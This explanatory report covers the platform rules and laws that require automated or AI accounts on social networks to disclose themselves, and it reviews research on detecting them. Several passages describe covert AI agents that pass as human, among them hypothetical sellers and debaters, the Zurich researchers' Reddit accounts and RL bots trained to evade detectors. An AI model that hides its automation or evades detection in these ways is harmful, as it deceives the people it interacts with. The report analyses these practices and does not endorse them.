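According to OpenTweet, X charges $0.015 for a plain post through the API and $0.20 for one with a link. Joan's 300 posts a month would cost $4.50, or $60 if each one linked to the ferry company's timetable. This pricing discourages links that would let commuters check what the bot posts.

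Joan needs X's written approval before she uses a language model to write replies to mentions. A fixed script could look up a sailing and reply once, without special permission, to a commuter who mentions the account to ask whether the 07:40 is running, because she has requested the reply. The API would accept a model's reply even without approval, because the commuter mentioned the account, so the bot could work and still break X's rules.

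The commuter may then write back. X's rules don't define "interaction", but the natural reading is that each new question allows one new answer. An agent that sends her another message an hour later, without a new question from her, has exceeded the limit.

X bans the keyword replies, and its Automation Rules list replies based on keyword searches alone as an example of abuse. Approval for an AI reply bot wouldn't help Joan, because an approved bot still has to obey the rule against unsolicited mentions. An Enterprise contract apparently wouldn't help either. It would remove the technical barrier, but the rule has no exception for Enterprise customers.

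She can get much of the benefit in other ways. The morning post could end with "Mention this account with a sailing time and the bot will answer". X's rules also count a repost as opting in, but a repost is neither a mention nor a quotation, so the API would presumably refuse the reply on an ordinary plan. Or the agent could search for posts from stranded commuters, which X allows within its usage limits, and send them to Joan, who would reply herself.

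### Reddit labels software, Instagram labels faces

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a sitewide label for bots on 25 March 2026, telling them to "wear name tags". According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), the labels began to appear on profiles on 31 March. Reddit labels software built on its own developer platform "Developer Platform App" and other automated accounts "App", whether their developers registered them or Reddit identified them. Social Media Today reported that Reddit would restrict and might ban bots it found without the label. An account that Reddit suspects is automated may have to verify that a person is behind it.

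Reddit's label depends on who operates the account, not who wrote the text. PPC Land (2026) noted that Huffman had declined to make a sitewide rule on AI-written text and leaves that decision to each community. Someone who pastes in a model's essay by hand therefore gets no label. A volunteer moderator could get one for running a script that handles routine tasks, even if she types all her comments herself, and Huffman acknowledged that this was a grey area. Following Reddit's advice to keep automation and personal use in separate accounts avoids most of the problem.

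On Reddit, registration will soon matter more than the label, because unregistered bots will lose access on 12 January 2027. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reported that about 14,000 apps had registered by October. In March, Reddit will close public access to its Data API. An agent built like Void would then have no public API to call. Reddit wants developers to move to its own platform, Devvit. The closure will also affect volunteer moderators, who depend on years of code written for the old system.

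In May 2026, Instagram introduced an optional "AI creator" label for people who regularly use AI tools, as Social Media Today reported at the time. On 31 August it renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and narrowed its purpose. Instagram explained that people dislike seeing a profile that seems human and later finding out that the person in it is AI-generated (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles*). Creators switch the label on themselves, and those who only use AI tools as part of their work don't need it, according to AlternativeTo's *Instagram adds new “AI-generated profile” label* (2026). If a profile features an AI-generated person and omits the label, Instagram may limit its reach and stop recommending it.

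Hutchinson expects the label to help users see whether a human runs a profile, but it can't do that reliably because Instagram's rule depends on whether the profile shows a generated person. A profile for an invented fashion model needs the label even if a person writes every caption, while a profile where an agent posts photographs of real ferries without anyone's help doesn't. The penalty for omitting a required label is also mild, since the profile stays online and simply reaches fewer people.

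### Facebook and five other networks

Facebook adopted the same approach on 2 December 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, reports that Facebook is replacing its "AI creator" label with "AI-generated Page", and will limit the reach of Pages that regularly show an AI-generated person without the label. Facebook will also stop recommending realistic AI-generated images, video or audio that the creator hasn't labelled, and will restrict the whole profile or Page of repeat offenders. These rules don't address automation, which Facebook handles through its developer tools. In 2025, those tools let software publish to Pages but not to personal profiles, and let a business's bot answer people on Messenger after they had written to it. Instagram's tools worked similarly for professional accounts.

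LinkedIn's rules are much stricter. In 2025, its user agreement banned the use of bots or other unauthorised automated methods to send messages or to write, like or share posts. Companies could publish through software that LinkedIn had approved. LinkedIn had no label for automated members because every profile was meant to belong to a real person.

TikTok's 2025 rules required creators to label realistic AI-generated content and prohibited using automation to run accounts in bulk. A developer could post through the API, but TikTok kept an app's posts private until it had audited the app.

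Bluesky invited people to build bots. In its 2025 developer documentation, it supplied sample code and told developers to let a bot reply, like or repost only when a user had tagged it. Operators can mark their own accounts as bots.

Mastodon runs on independent servers that each set their own rules. The software lets operators mark an account as automated, but each server's administrators decide which bots to admit and what they may do. The agent that appealed to jaz against its suspension was contesting one server's policy, and another server might have allowed the agent.

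Wikipedia has the most demanding approval process. Under the English edition's bot policy in 2025, an operator described the proposed task in public, and experienced volunteers decided whether to allow it, usually after a limited trial. The bot used its own account, with a name that identified it as a bot. Approval covered only the task described, so the process suits a program that corrects broken links but is poorly suited to an agent that chooses its own tasks.

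The networks differ most in who applies a label and what the label describes. The entries for LinkedIn, TikTok, Bluesky, Mastodon and Wikipedia give their 2025 rules. The entries for Instagram and Facebook also give 2025 rules on automation, approval and contact.

| Platform | Is automation allowed? | Who labels? | Is approval needed? | May an agent start contact? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
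| X | Yes, through the official API | The operator switches on "Automated" and names herself in the profile | Yes, for AI-written replies | No | Loss of API access or suspension, permanent for browser automation |
| Reddit | Yes, within its rules | Reddit, after registration or detection | Registration, compulsory for API access from January 2027 | The label policy has no rule on this; communities set their own | Restriction or ban |
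| Instagram | Yes, through official tools | The creator, but only for an AI-generated person or realistic AI content | Yes, for most apps that serve other people's accounts | Not through the official tools | Less reach, no recommendations |
| Facebook | Yes, for Pages | As on Instagram | As on Instagram | Not on Messenger | Less reach, then limits on the whole profile or Page |
| LinkedIn | Only through approved software | No label for automation | Yes | No | Restriction or closure of the account |
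| TikTok | Posting through the API; no bulk accounts | The creator or TikTok, for AI content only | Yes, an audit before an app's posts become public | The posting API has no function for it | Removal of posts or account |
| Bluesky | Yes | The operator | No | No, a user must tag the bot | Removal of the account |
| Mastodon | Each server decides | The operator ticks a box | Each server decides | Each server decides | Limits or suspension by the server |
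| English Wikipedia | Yes, for approved tasks | The bot's name, and a mark that Wikipedia grants after approval | Yes, from volunteers | Only if the approved task includes it | Block |

### Where the rules fall short

Labels for AI content don't reveal whether an account is automated. Instagram's December rules, as described by Sunnetci (2026) in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*, cover photorealistic images and video and realistic-sounding audio. They exempt cartoons and minor edits and don't mention text, so an agent that only writes comments has nothing to label. X is also testing labels, which Hutchinson (2026) describes in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*. They show how AI was used in a post and let its author dispute the finding. These labels may be informative about the post, but they don't show whether a person posted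 it.

These labels also depend on creators, who have a reason not to add them. Sunnetci reports that Instagram says labelling a post won't itself reduce its visibility. But viewers may engage with the post less, as they did in Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer's experiments. A creator who expects this will weigh it against the chance that Instagram detects the missing label, and the company admits that its systems can't identify every AI-generated post. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce the new rules effectively because its platforms already carry so much unlabelled material.

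Even automation labels leave out a lot of information. X requires the most disclosure of the large commercial networks, since under its guidelines an app's purpose should also be clear to users. But an operator on X doesn't have to disclose what share of the posts a person reads before publication. Wikipedia came closer to covering this, since its application form included a question about whether a bot would run automatically or under supervision.

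The opt-in rules have their own gap, which affects bystanders. X treats a mention as a request, so anybody can call a bot into a conversation by tagging it. For example, X's guidelines approve an app that collects a thread's posts into one text when somebody mentions it. The person who tags the app has opted in, but the author of the thread hasn't. Similarly, if a neighbour tags Saltmouth Boats Bot under a man's post about his lost dog, the bot can send the man ferry times without breaking the rules.

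Agents that use a web browser fit the rules worst, because nearly everything X requires of an automated account assumes that it uses the API. The operator turns on the "Automated" label in the settings of a registered app, which a browser agent doesn't have. The February limit doesn't affect browser agents either, since it blocks only replies sent through the API. X bans browser automation outright, so an operator who follows the rules can technically do less than one who breaks them. For example, Joan's registered bot can't reply to a stranded commuter who forgot to mention the bot, but a covert browser agent can reply to her and five hundred others until X notices.

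The ban also affects people who mean no harm. A man whose hands shake might dictate his posts to an agent that types them into the website for him. The account is still his, but he seems to be breaking the rule against scripting the site. Reddit has at least acknowledged the problem. Huffman named "web agents" among the things that might make Reddit ask for proof that an account belongs to a person, and PPC Land places them in the grey zone between permitted bots and spam. Reddit's policy can't handle an account that a person and Muse take turns using, because the person would pass the check and then hand the account back to Muse.

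X protects account owners when an agent acts through their accounts. A service must describe the automated actions it will take, get the owner's express consent to them, and stop when asked. Signing in doesn't count as consent. X also requires services that let people post to show them exactly what they are about to publish. Under such terms, Matt Robb's agent probably couldn't have sent "Yep, I'm here!" without showing it to him first. The man at the door would have benefited only indirectly, because these rules give the recipient of a message no right to know that an agent wrote it.

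The platforms also run AI accounts of their own. Meta tried it with its 28 characters and has since built its Meta AI chatbot into Facebook and Instagram, while Muse acts for people through their ordinary profiles. X has Grok, which answers users who tag it. X therefore decides whether to approve AI reply bots that compete with Grok for attention, and its guidelines forbid developers to train AI models on X data, with an exception for Grok. A commuter has the same interest in knowing that she is talking to software whether Joan or Meta runs it, so a rule meant to protect her should bind both, even though a company may have good reasons for vetting outsiders more carefully than its own staff.

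### Is it wrong to break a platform's terms?

An operator who hides that an account on X is run by an agent breaks the platform's terms and misleads people. Misleading them would be wrong even without rules, so breaking the terms might seem to make the conduct no worse.

Platform rules affect how misleading an undisclosed agent is, because they shape what people expect. On a network where automated accounts carry labels, the lack of a label suggests that a person runs the account, even to users who haven't read the terms. Not disclosing an agent is therefore more misleading on X, which has such a label, than on a network that has never asked for one. X also tells developers, "Don't surprise or mislead users", which is a fair standard whether or not a platform requires it.

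Another reason to follow the rules is that the operator agreed to them. This argument is weak for ordinary users, who click past terms they haven't read and couldn't negotiate, but it is stronger for developers. Joan would have to tell X in writing what her software was for, and X would grant her access based on her answer. If she described ferry alerts and then ran an agent to fight the harbour fees, she would have obtained access by deceit. She would also be treating other operators unfairly, because they have given up unsolicited replies and their restraint would make hers more noticeable.

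The platforms write the terms alone and mainly for themselves. X reserves the right to change its Developer Policy without notice. The policy forbids developers to use the API to count X's active users or daily posts, or to measure its performance for commercial or competitive purposes. It also forbids them to publish research that measures or tries to identify rule-breaking behaviour on X unless they have X's written permission. A researcher who used the API to estimate how many accounts on X were covert bots would need X's permission to publish a result that might embarrass it. X says it supports research that improves conversation on the network, and it has separate arrangements for researchers who get access under European law. Even so, publishing the estimate without permission does not seem to wrong any user.

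The moral weight of a term depends largely on whom it protects, which isn't always easy to establish because many terms protect both the company and its users. The ban on scraping, which means copying data from the site by program, preserves X's income from the API, but it also makes it harder for strangers to keep posts that their authors have deleted. In August 2021, Facebook and its critics disagreed over whom such a ban protected, after the company disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them. Facebook objected to the scraping and cited users' privacy, while the researchers denied that they were collecting private information. If the researchers were right, the project showed the public who was paying to influence it, with the volunteers' consent and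 without harming other users.

Public-interest research can override a term in a case like that. The researcher should be able to show that her question matters to people outside her field and that she can't answer it by asking permission or using an official route. She should also be able to name the interest the term serves and explain why her study doesn't harm users' share of that interest. A commercial operator whose only objection is that the rules are expensive can't meet that standard, and neither can Joan if she scripts the website to save $60 a month.

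The argument doesn't apply to covert agents. Running unlabelled agents to test whether they change people's minds breaks a term that protects the people being studied, whereas counting bots breaks one that shields the company from scrutiny. The public value of the findings doesn't override those people's right to know what they are dealing with. The same is true of rules that users make for themselves, such as the community rules that the Zurich researchers broke on Reddit. If anything, these deserve more respect than a company's terms, because the people they protect helped write them.

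A researcher who does break a platform's contract should break no more of it than her research question requires. If she publishes her count of covert accounts without X's permission, she should say so in the paper, and she must still delete her copies of a user's posts within a day of being asked.

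## What does the law require?

An operator has to obey the law even on a network with no rules about bots, but the law often requires less than X does. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required anyone who builds an AI system that converses with the public to make sure people know it is AI. California's bot law, in force since 2019, covers only deception meant to sell something or influence an election. We assume in this section that Saltmouth is on the Irish coast, so EU law applies to Joan.

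### The EU's duty to inform

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 50 sets out its transparency rules, some of which apply to providers and others to deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If Joan assembles an agent from a model, instructions and a memory and runs it as Saltmouth Boats Bot, she is probably its provider. If she subscribes to a ready-made agent, the company that sells it is the provider and she is at most a deployer.

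The main duty falls on providers alone. Under the first paragraph of the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, they must design any AI system intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count bots on social networks among these systems. Interaction means an exchange, so this duty doesn't cover an account that posts but can't respond. Nor does it cover Joan's timetable script, which isn't AI. The duty lapses for a particular message only if a person has properly reviewed it and sent it herself, not merely because she could have stepped in.

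The guidelines add that an agent must disclose whom it is acting for. If Muse sold a keyboard in Dublin, it would have to tell the buyer both that it was an AI and whose keyboard it was selling. Article 50 itself mentions only the first disclosure. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may decide that the Commission has interpreted the article too broadly.

People must receive the information clearly, and no later than their first interaction with the system. The European Commission rejects several methods, including a notice in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark and a vague reference to an "assistant". Joan's honest profile isn't one of them, but a notice that people easily miss doesn't count, so the agent should also say in its first reply to each person that it is automated. It must also disclose this whenever somebody asks, so it can't answer "No,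 I'm a person". One notice is usually enough, though the Commission expects reminders in riskier conversations, such as those with people in distress.

Providers needn't inform people when the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission interprets this narrowly. There must be almost no doubt, and people who know that chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one. Its examples of obvious AI include coding assistants for professional developers and characters in single-player video games. A provider can't rely on the exception if the audience includes children or elderly people for whom the AI is less obvious, so it will rarely apply to an agent on an open social network.

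### Synthetic media and news

The second paragraph of Article 50 also requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format. Software can detect this mark, but it isn't visible to people scrolling through a feed. The third paragraph covers systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it rarely applies to an agent that only reads text.

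The fourth paragraph gives deployers two duties, one of which is to disclose deep fakes. These are generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places, objects or events and falsely appear authentic. A generated picture of waves breaking over the real Saltmouth pier would need a label, but a portrait of Old Pete might not, because he doesn't exist. Instagram's profile label, by contrast, is meant for invented people like him.

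Deployers must also disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission includes local matters and public services in this category, and gives the example of a storm warning on a weather institute's social media profile. Notices of ferry cancellations in a town that depends on the ferry probably qualify. Advertising usually doesn't, unless it makes claims about subjects such as health or consumer safety.

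This duty has an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling isn't enough. The public should be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact them. If an AI changes the substance of the text after the review, the exception no longer applies. Joan knows boats, so she could meet this standard for the posts she reads if she checks each one against the timetable.

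Joan may not need the exception. The Act exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and she earns nothing from the account. The Commission applies this exemption even to deep fakes that private individuals spread on social media. But the exemption doesn't cover providers, so if Joan built the agent herself, she still has to make sure it tells people they're interacting with an AI, even if she releases the code as open source.

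The Act also excludes AI systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for scientific research. In the Commission's example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation don't have to reveal the AI. Researchers must still follow research ethics and data protection rules, and they lose the exclusion if the system also serves another purpose.

### What applies in December 2026

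All of Article 50 of the EU AI Act now applies. Most of it took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of existing generative systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), that law took effect on 27 July and also postponed most rules on high-risk AI until at least December 2027. The law didn't postpone the duty to inform people. Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, reported just before the December deadline that the marking duty would soon apply to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

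The European Commission approved the content of its AI transparency guidelines in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, but put off formal adoption until every language version was ready. The page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

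National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50, and the Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model. Anyone may complain to them. They can fine an offender up to €15 million, or a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more. For small firms, the limit is the lower figure. Kovalchuk (2026) argues in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that the rules can't by themselves deal with broader threats such as foreign interference. One practical reason is that operators who hide an account's automation will often hide their own identity too, which can prevent authorities from finding and fining them.

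### California's narrower ban

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), or SB 1001, defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Saltmouth Boats Bot fits this definition because Joan checks so little of what it publishes. An account that a person runs by day and a script runs by night may not fit it. Matt Robb's profile presumably wouldn't either, even while Muse was selling his keyboard from it, because most of what appears there is his own.

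SB 1001 makes an operator liable only if he intends to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication. The deception must also be meant to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election. An operator whose bot poses as a person but tells the truth about the product can therefore argue that he deceived nobody about the content. He also avoids liability if he discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously.

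The ban applies to bots "online", which includes public websites and apps of any size. The law's threshold of 10 million monthly US visitors does not exempt small networks. It is part of the definition of an "online platform", a term that matters only in a clause relieving those platforms' service providers of any duty.

SB 1001 sets no penalty, so enforcement depends on other laws, mainly the unfair competition law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), district attorneys, some city and county lawyers, and people who have lost money or property are among those who can sue under that law. Deceived shoppers are therefore more likely to be able to sue themselves than deceived voters, who normally haven't lost money or property.

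### Attempts to widen it

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), or AB 410, would have extended the state's bot disclosure rules beyond sales and votes. It covered any account or application that runs substantially on generative AI and that a reasonable person could take for a human. The operator would have had to ensure that the bot disclosed what it was in its first message, answered truthfully when asked, and didn't otherwise mislead people about its identity. Each violation could have cost $1,000. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2, and Microsoft supported it. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410* (2025) warned of unknown but potentially significant costs to the courts. The bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025.

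California has since regulated particular kinds of chatbot. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can maintain a relationship with a user and meet the user's social needs. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) summarises a law enacted on 28 September 2026 that bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human. Violations can cost $5,000 the first time and $10,000 after that. Neither law clearly covers an independent account that argues with strangers, although an agent that remembers its followers and consoles them might count as a companion chatbot under SB 243.

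Other states have mostly taken the same approach. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states with chatbot laws by June 2026. The law firm Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* describes their differences. In Maine, a business must disclose a chatbot that a reasonable consumer could take for a person. Utah generally requires disclosure only when a consumer clearly asks, but has a stricter rule for sensitive matters such as health or financial advice. New York requires AI companions to identify themselves at the start of an interaction. Similar laws on companions take effect in Washington and Oregon on 1 January 2027. These laws give little protection to someone who argues with a bot about a public issue such as harbour fees, because that person is neither buying from the bot nor using it as a companion.

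Federal law appears to have no general requirement that bots identify themselves. Daily Journal's *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* listed several federal transparency bills, but Congress had passed none of them when the article appeared. Federal law does ban deceptive commercial practices, and that ban covers sellers who use bots.

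### China labels the content

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, regulate content rather than accounts. Services that generate text, images, audio or video generally have to add one label that people can notice and another in the file's metadata. Anyone who posts the result must declare that it is AI-generated. Platforms must check for the metadata label and, depending on what they find, tell readers that a post is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places no such duty on a platform that only hosts other people's posts.

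The Chinese rules therefore cover an autonomous account that debates people without disclosing what it is, even if it isn't selling anything. But they also require the same label on a post that a model drafted and Joan published herself, so the label, like the platforms' content labels, doesn't show whether an account is autonomous.

### Three accounts under two laws

Suppose three agents operate in Saltmouth and in a similar harbour town in California. A clothing shop runs Marnie, an invented rower who replies to strangers and praises the shop's waterproofs. A resident runs Old Pete, who argues against higher harbour fees and sells nothing. A university runs Harbour Study Bot, which is labelled as automated and run by the university, but the label omits that it is curt with every second person.

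| Account | Article 50 of the EU AI Act | California's SB 1001 |
|---|---|---|
| Marnie, the covert seller | Covered, but the shop may escape if it uses a ready-made agent | Covered if the shop knowingly deceives people about what Marnie tells them |
| Old Pete, the covert debater | Covered, but the resident may escape if she uses a ready-made agent | Escapes, unless the aim is to influence a vote in an election |
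| Harbour Study Bot | Complies, and may not need its label | Complies, and doesn't need its label |

If the shop built Marnie, it is her provider and has broken Article 50. If it bought a ready-made agent and told it to pose as a rower, the provider's duty falls on the company that made the agent. The authorities could ask that company why its product allows this. They could still pursue the shop under consumer law, because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from posing as consumers. California law requires deception about content, and Marnie's claim to have worn the jacket all winter meets that requirement. A case against the shop would be weaker if she gave only the correct price and a link.

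Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to Old Pete, an automated account, even though he sells nothing. But a resident who runs him with a ready-made agent for a private campaign has no provider's duty, and probably no duty to label text on public matters. In California, she can let Old Pete falsely claim to have worked on the boats for thirty years, because the harbour authority, not voters, sets the fees. The same claim could be unlawful if the town put the fees to a ballot.

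The university could probably remove its bot's label without breaking either law if it built the system solely for research and wasn't trying to influence an election. Neither law requires it to reveal the experiment. A covert study of how well an agent changes people's minds may therefore be lawful under both, and its subjects have to rely on research consent rules for protection.

### The free-speech objection

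California's law is narrow partly because the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that compel speech as well as those that suppress it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) notes that the committee had already raised constitutional concerns about SB 1001 in 2018. When the legislature considered AB 410, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that requiring disclosure from all bots, rather than only malicious or deceptive ones, would be unconstitutional and would serve no significant interest. On this view, requiring a bot to disclose itself compels human speech, because people write the answers that some chatbots deliver and program even the sophisticated ones.

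One reply is that an autonomous agent's words may not be anyone's protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that technology can weaken the link between an AI's output and a human's right to speak. This is plausible for an agent like Void, which can choose what to write about, but much less so for Old Pete, because the resident told him what to argue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the legal scholar Eugene Volokh and his colleagues, who accept that AI output may well carry the ideas of people who craft it to express their own views. If courts relied on this reply alone, a tightly scripted propaganda account would have more protection than an agent that nobody directed.

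Supporters of disclosure have a better reply, which is that even if Old Pete's posts are the resident's own speech, the rule lets him make any argument and requires him to add only one fact. The committee cites a federal appeals court, which wrote in 2018 that courts review disclosure rules less strictly and routinely uphold them. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the case concerned New York's demand that charities report their donors to the state, and in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's version of that requirement.

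A rule requiring operators to give their names would be harder to defend than one requiring only an "automated" label. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and an American version of the EU guidance on agents could fail for the same reason. Even a labeling rule could threaten anonymity if officials made people reveal their identities to prove they weren't bots.

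SB 1001 would probably survive a First Amendment challenge where it covers sales, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. A broader rule has the best chance if it requires only a short notice, and only on autonomous accounts that people could mistake for a person. AB 410 took roughly that form after the committee's amendments. Its supporters would still have had to show that people have a strong enough interest in knowing an account is autonomous, even when nobody is trying to sell them anything.

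### When an agent remembers people

Saltmouth Boats Bot can satisfy Article 50 and still break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. An agent that keeps notes on individual users, as Void does, processes their personal data. If it uses the notes to assess somebody's interests, health or likely behaviour, that is profiling under the GDPR. The operator is responsible, because she decides what the data is for and how the agent uses it.

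Joan needs a legal basis for keeping such notes. She could ask for consent, or rely on a legitimate interest that the user's interests don't outweigh. Remembering that a commuter takes the 07:40 might pass that test, but working out how to change the commuter's mind about harbour fees probably wouldn't. Joan also has to tell people what she keeps and why, and give them ways to see it, correct it, object to its use or have it deleted. Telling them that they are talking to AI doesn't meet these requirements.

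The rules are stricter for information about health and political opinions. Joan generally needs explicit consent unless an exception applies, such as when the person has clearly made the information public herself. That exception doesn't cover a commuter who mentions a hospital visit in a private message, or a man whose politics the agent has guessed from his complaints about the harbour.

Joan's amateur status helps her less under the GDPR than under the AI Act. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but in 2003 the Court of Justice refused to apply an identical exemption in an earlier law to a Swedish parish volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page. Researchers have to follow the GDPR too, though it makes some allowances for their work. According to White & Case, proposed EU changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in summer 2026. Joan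 can avoid most of these duties by switching off the agent's memory of individual users, which a ferry account hardly needs.

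## Can anyone tell when an account hides its automation?

Hidden automation is sometimes detectable, but rarely from reading a few posts. A platform sees far more than its users do and can often catch an operator who runs many accounts. A single covert agent that posts at a human pace is much harder to identify, and the methods that might catch it also misidentify real people as automated. Disclosure rules therefore depend heavily on operators choosing to obey them.

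### What a platform can look for

Suppose the resident behind Old Pete adds forty more invented skippers, all unlabelled and all against the harbour fees. The network could start by checking when and how quickly the accounts post. An account that posts all day and night, or answers a long post within two seconds, probably isn't a person typing. But timing is weak evidence by itself, because Joan's scheduler also posts at regular times and some people post very fast.

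The network's servers also record the address, device and software behind each visit. Forty skippers who all connect from one data centre would look odd, although forty students in one college might also share an address. Links between accounts are often more revealing. If the skippers joined in the same week, follow one another and like the same posts within minutes, one operator probably runs them all. This evidence doesn't help detect an agent that works alone.

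Users can report signs of automation that software misses. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) studied Botometer, a free tool from Indiana University that scored Twitter accounts from 0 (human-like) to 1 (bot-like) on about a thousand features. Some users explained why they thought an account was a bot or partly automated. They mentioned coordination between accounts, which a tool that scores one account at a time can't detect, and scripted private messages, which no outside tool can access.

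Outsiders have since lost much of their evidence. People made about 520 checks a day on Botometer in June 2023, and almost none by early July, after Twitter restricted its API. The tool returned in 2024, but only with old scores.

### Why the text gives less away

Older bots often repeated themselves, but a language model can give each account a different complaint in different words, at almost no cost. Elmas notes that researchers have therefore proposed relying more on an account's history, which is harder to fake than a post. That history can still mislead if someone has hijacked an old account.

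Programs that detect AI-written text look for subtler patterns. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero measures how surprising the word choices are and how much that surprise varies, while Pangram uses a neural network trained to tell human text from AI text.

Experts disagree about how well AI text detectors work. According to the University of Florida (2026), a paper by Patrick Traynor and his colleagues concluded that current detectors are neither effective nor robust. But in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth withdrew part of his criticism after talking to independent computer scientists. He now accepts that Pangram is quite accurate on text written entirely by a major model, even in short passages, though he still doubts that the companies' error rates hold in real use.

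A detector may also recognise some models and miss others. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), one open detector could reliably identify Reddit comments only if GPT-4o had written them. Another could also identify those by Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are old by now, so neither result gives moderators much reason to expect that these detectors would recognise a newer one.

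Even a perfect text detector wouldn't settle whether an account is automated, because machine-written text and automated posting don't always go together.

Asking a language model to judge the whole account doesn't necessarily help either. In *MAG-Bot* (2026), a model read each account's profile and up to 20 recent tweets, and classified 56 of 100 accounts correctly. About 72% of the accounts in the test set were bots, so a program that always answered "bot" would probably have done better.

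### How well people do

People do better than chance on some detection tasks, but not well enough to be reliable. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants compared real Reddit conversations with ones written by language models and failed to identify the human one 39% of the time. Longer threads made no significant difference. Participants who recognised the AI conversations often found them too polite and free of slang, traits that an operator's instructions could change.

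*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment closer to ordinary use. Over five days, people used a test network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots, which had learned to spread opinions while avoiding an automatic detector. The participants knew there might be bots and could earn a bonus for spotting them, but nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. Bots made up 47% of the accounts reported once and 63% of those reported twice.

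The researchers then combined the reports, giving more weight to people who had reported accurately. About 67% of the accounts this method flagged were bots, and it found 51% of all the bots. Without retraining, existing detection programs were only 39% to 56% accurate on a set of accounts that was about half bots, which is little better than guessing. One program labeled every account a bot. Retraining on data from the test network improved the programs considerably, but a platform facing a new campaign wouldn't have such data at the start.

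These exact figures may not apply to other networks. Only 86 of the participants actively used the site, most of them young men, and the study recruited everyone through a paid-task website. But the participants were looking for bots, unlike most people scrolling through a feed. Reddit users failed to recognise the University of Zurich's AI accounts, although Reddit's filters caught some.

Groups of people can also become too suspicious. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, Elmas (2026) followed a Reddit community that judges whether images and videos are real. The community was right 72% of the time on posts whose submitters knew the answer, but it tended to mistake real media for AI, and did so more as the year went on. Members rarely traced an image to its source, which takes longer than looking for visual flaws such as odd hands but usually gives better evidence.

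### Who gets mistaken for a bot

A detector with a small error rate can still harm many people, because people usually outnumber covert agents. If 100 of a network's 10,000 accounts are covert agents, a detector that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people will flag 90 agents and 99 people. More than half of the flagged accounts are then human.

*How An AI Detector Made Me Trust People Less*, by Watkins, reports that Pangram claims a far lower rate, one false positive in 10,000. Reddit had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025. If Pangram checked one human-written post from each of them in a day, it would still wrongly flag about 12,000 people at that rate. Watkins also found that when the detector labeled posts in his own feed, he stopped reading the posts and looked at the labels instead.

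People suspect many accounts that software rates as human-like. Elmas counted 834,749 accounts that people had checked on Botometer between 2020 and 2023. These accounts were older than average and more likely to post about politics or cryptocurrency. Botometer scored 31.5% of them as human-like and 16.5% as bot-like, with the rest in between. It makes mistakes too, so its scores don't prove which accounts were human. But among accounts that at least five people checked on the same day, the bot-like share was 28.3%, which fits La Gatta and colleagues' finding that several reports are better evidence than one.

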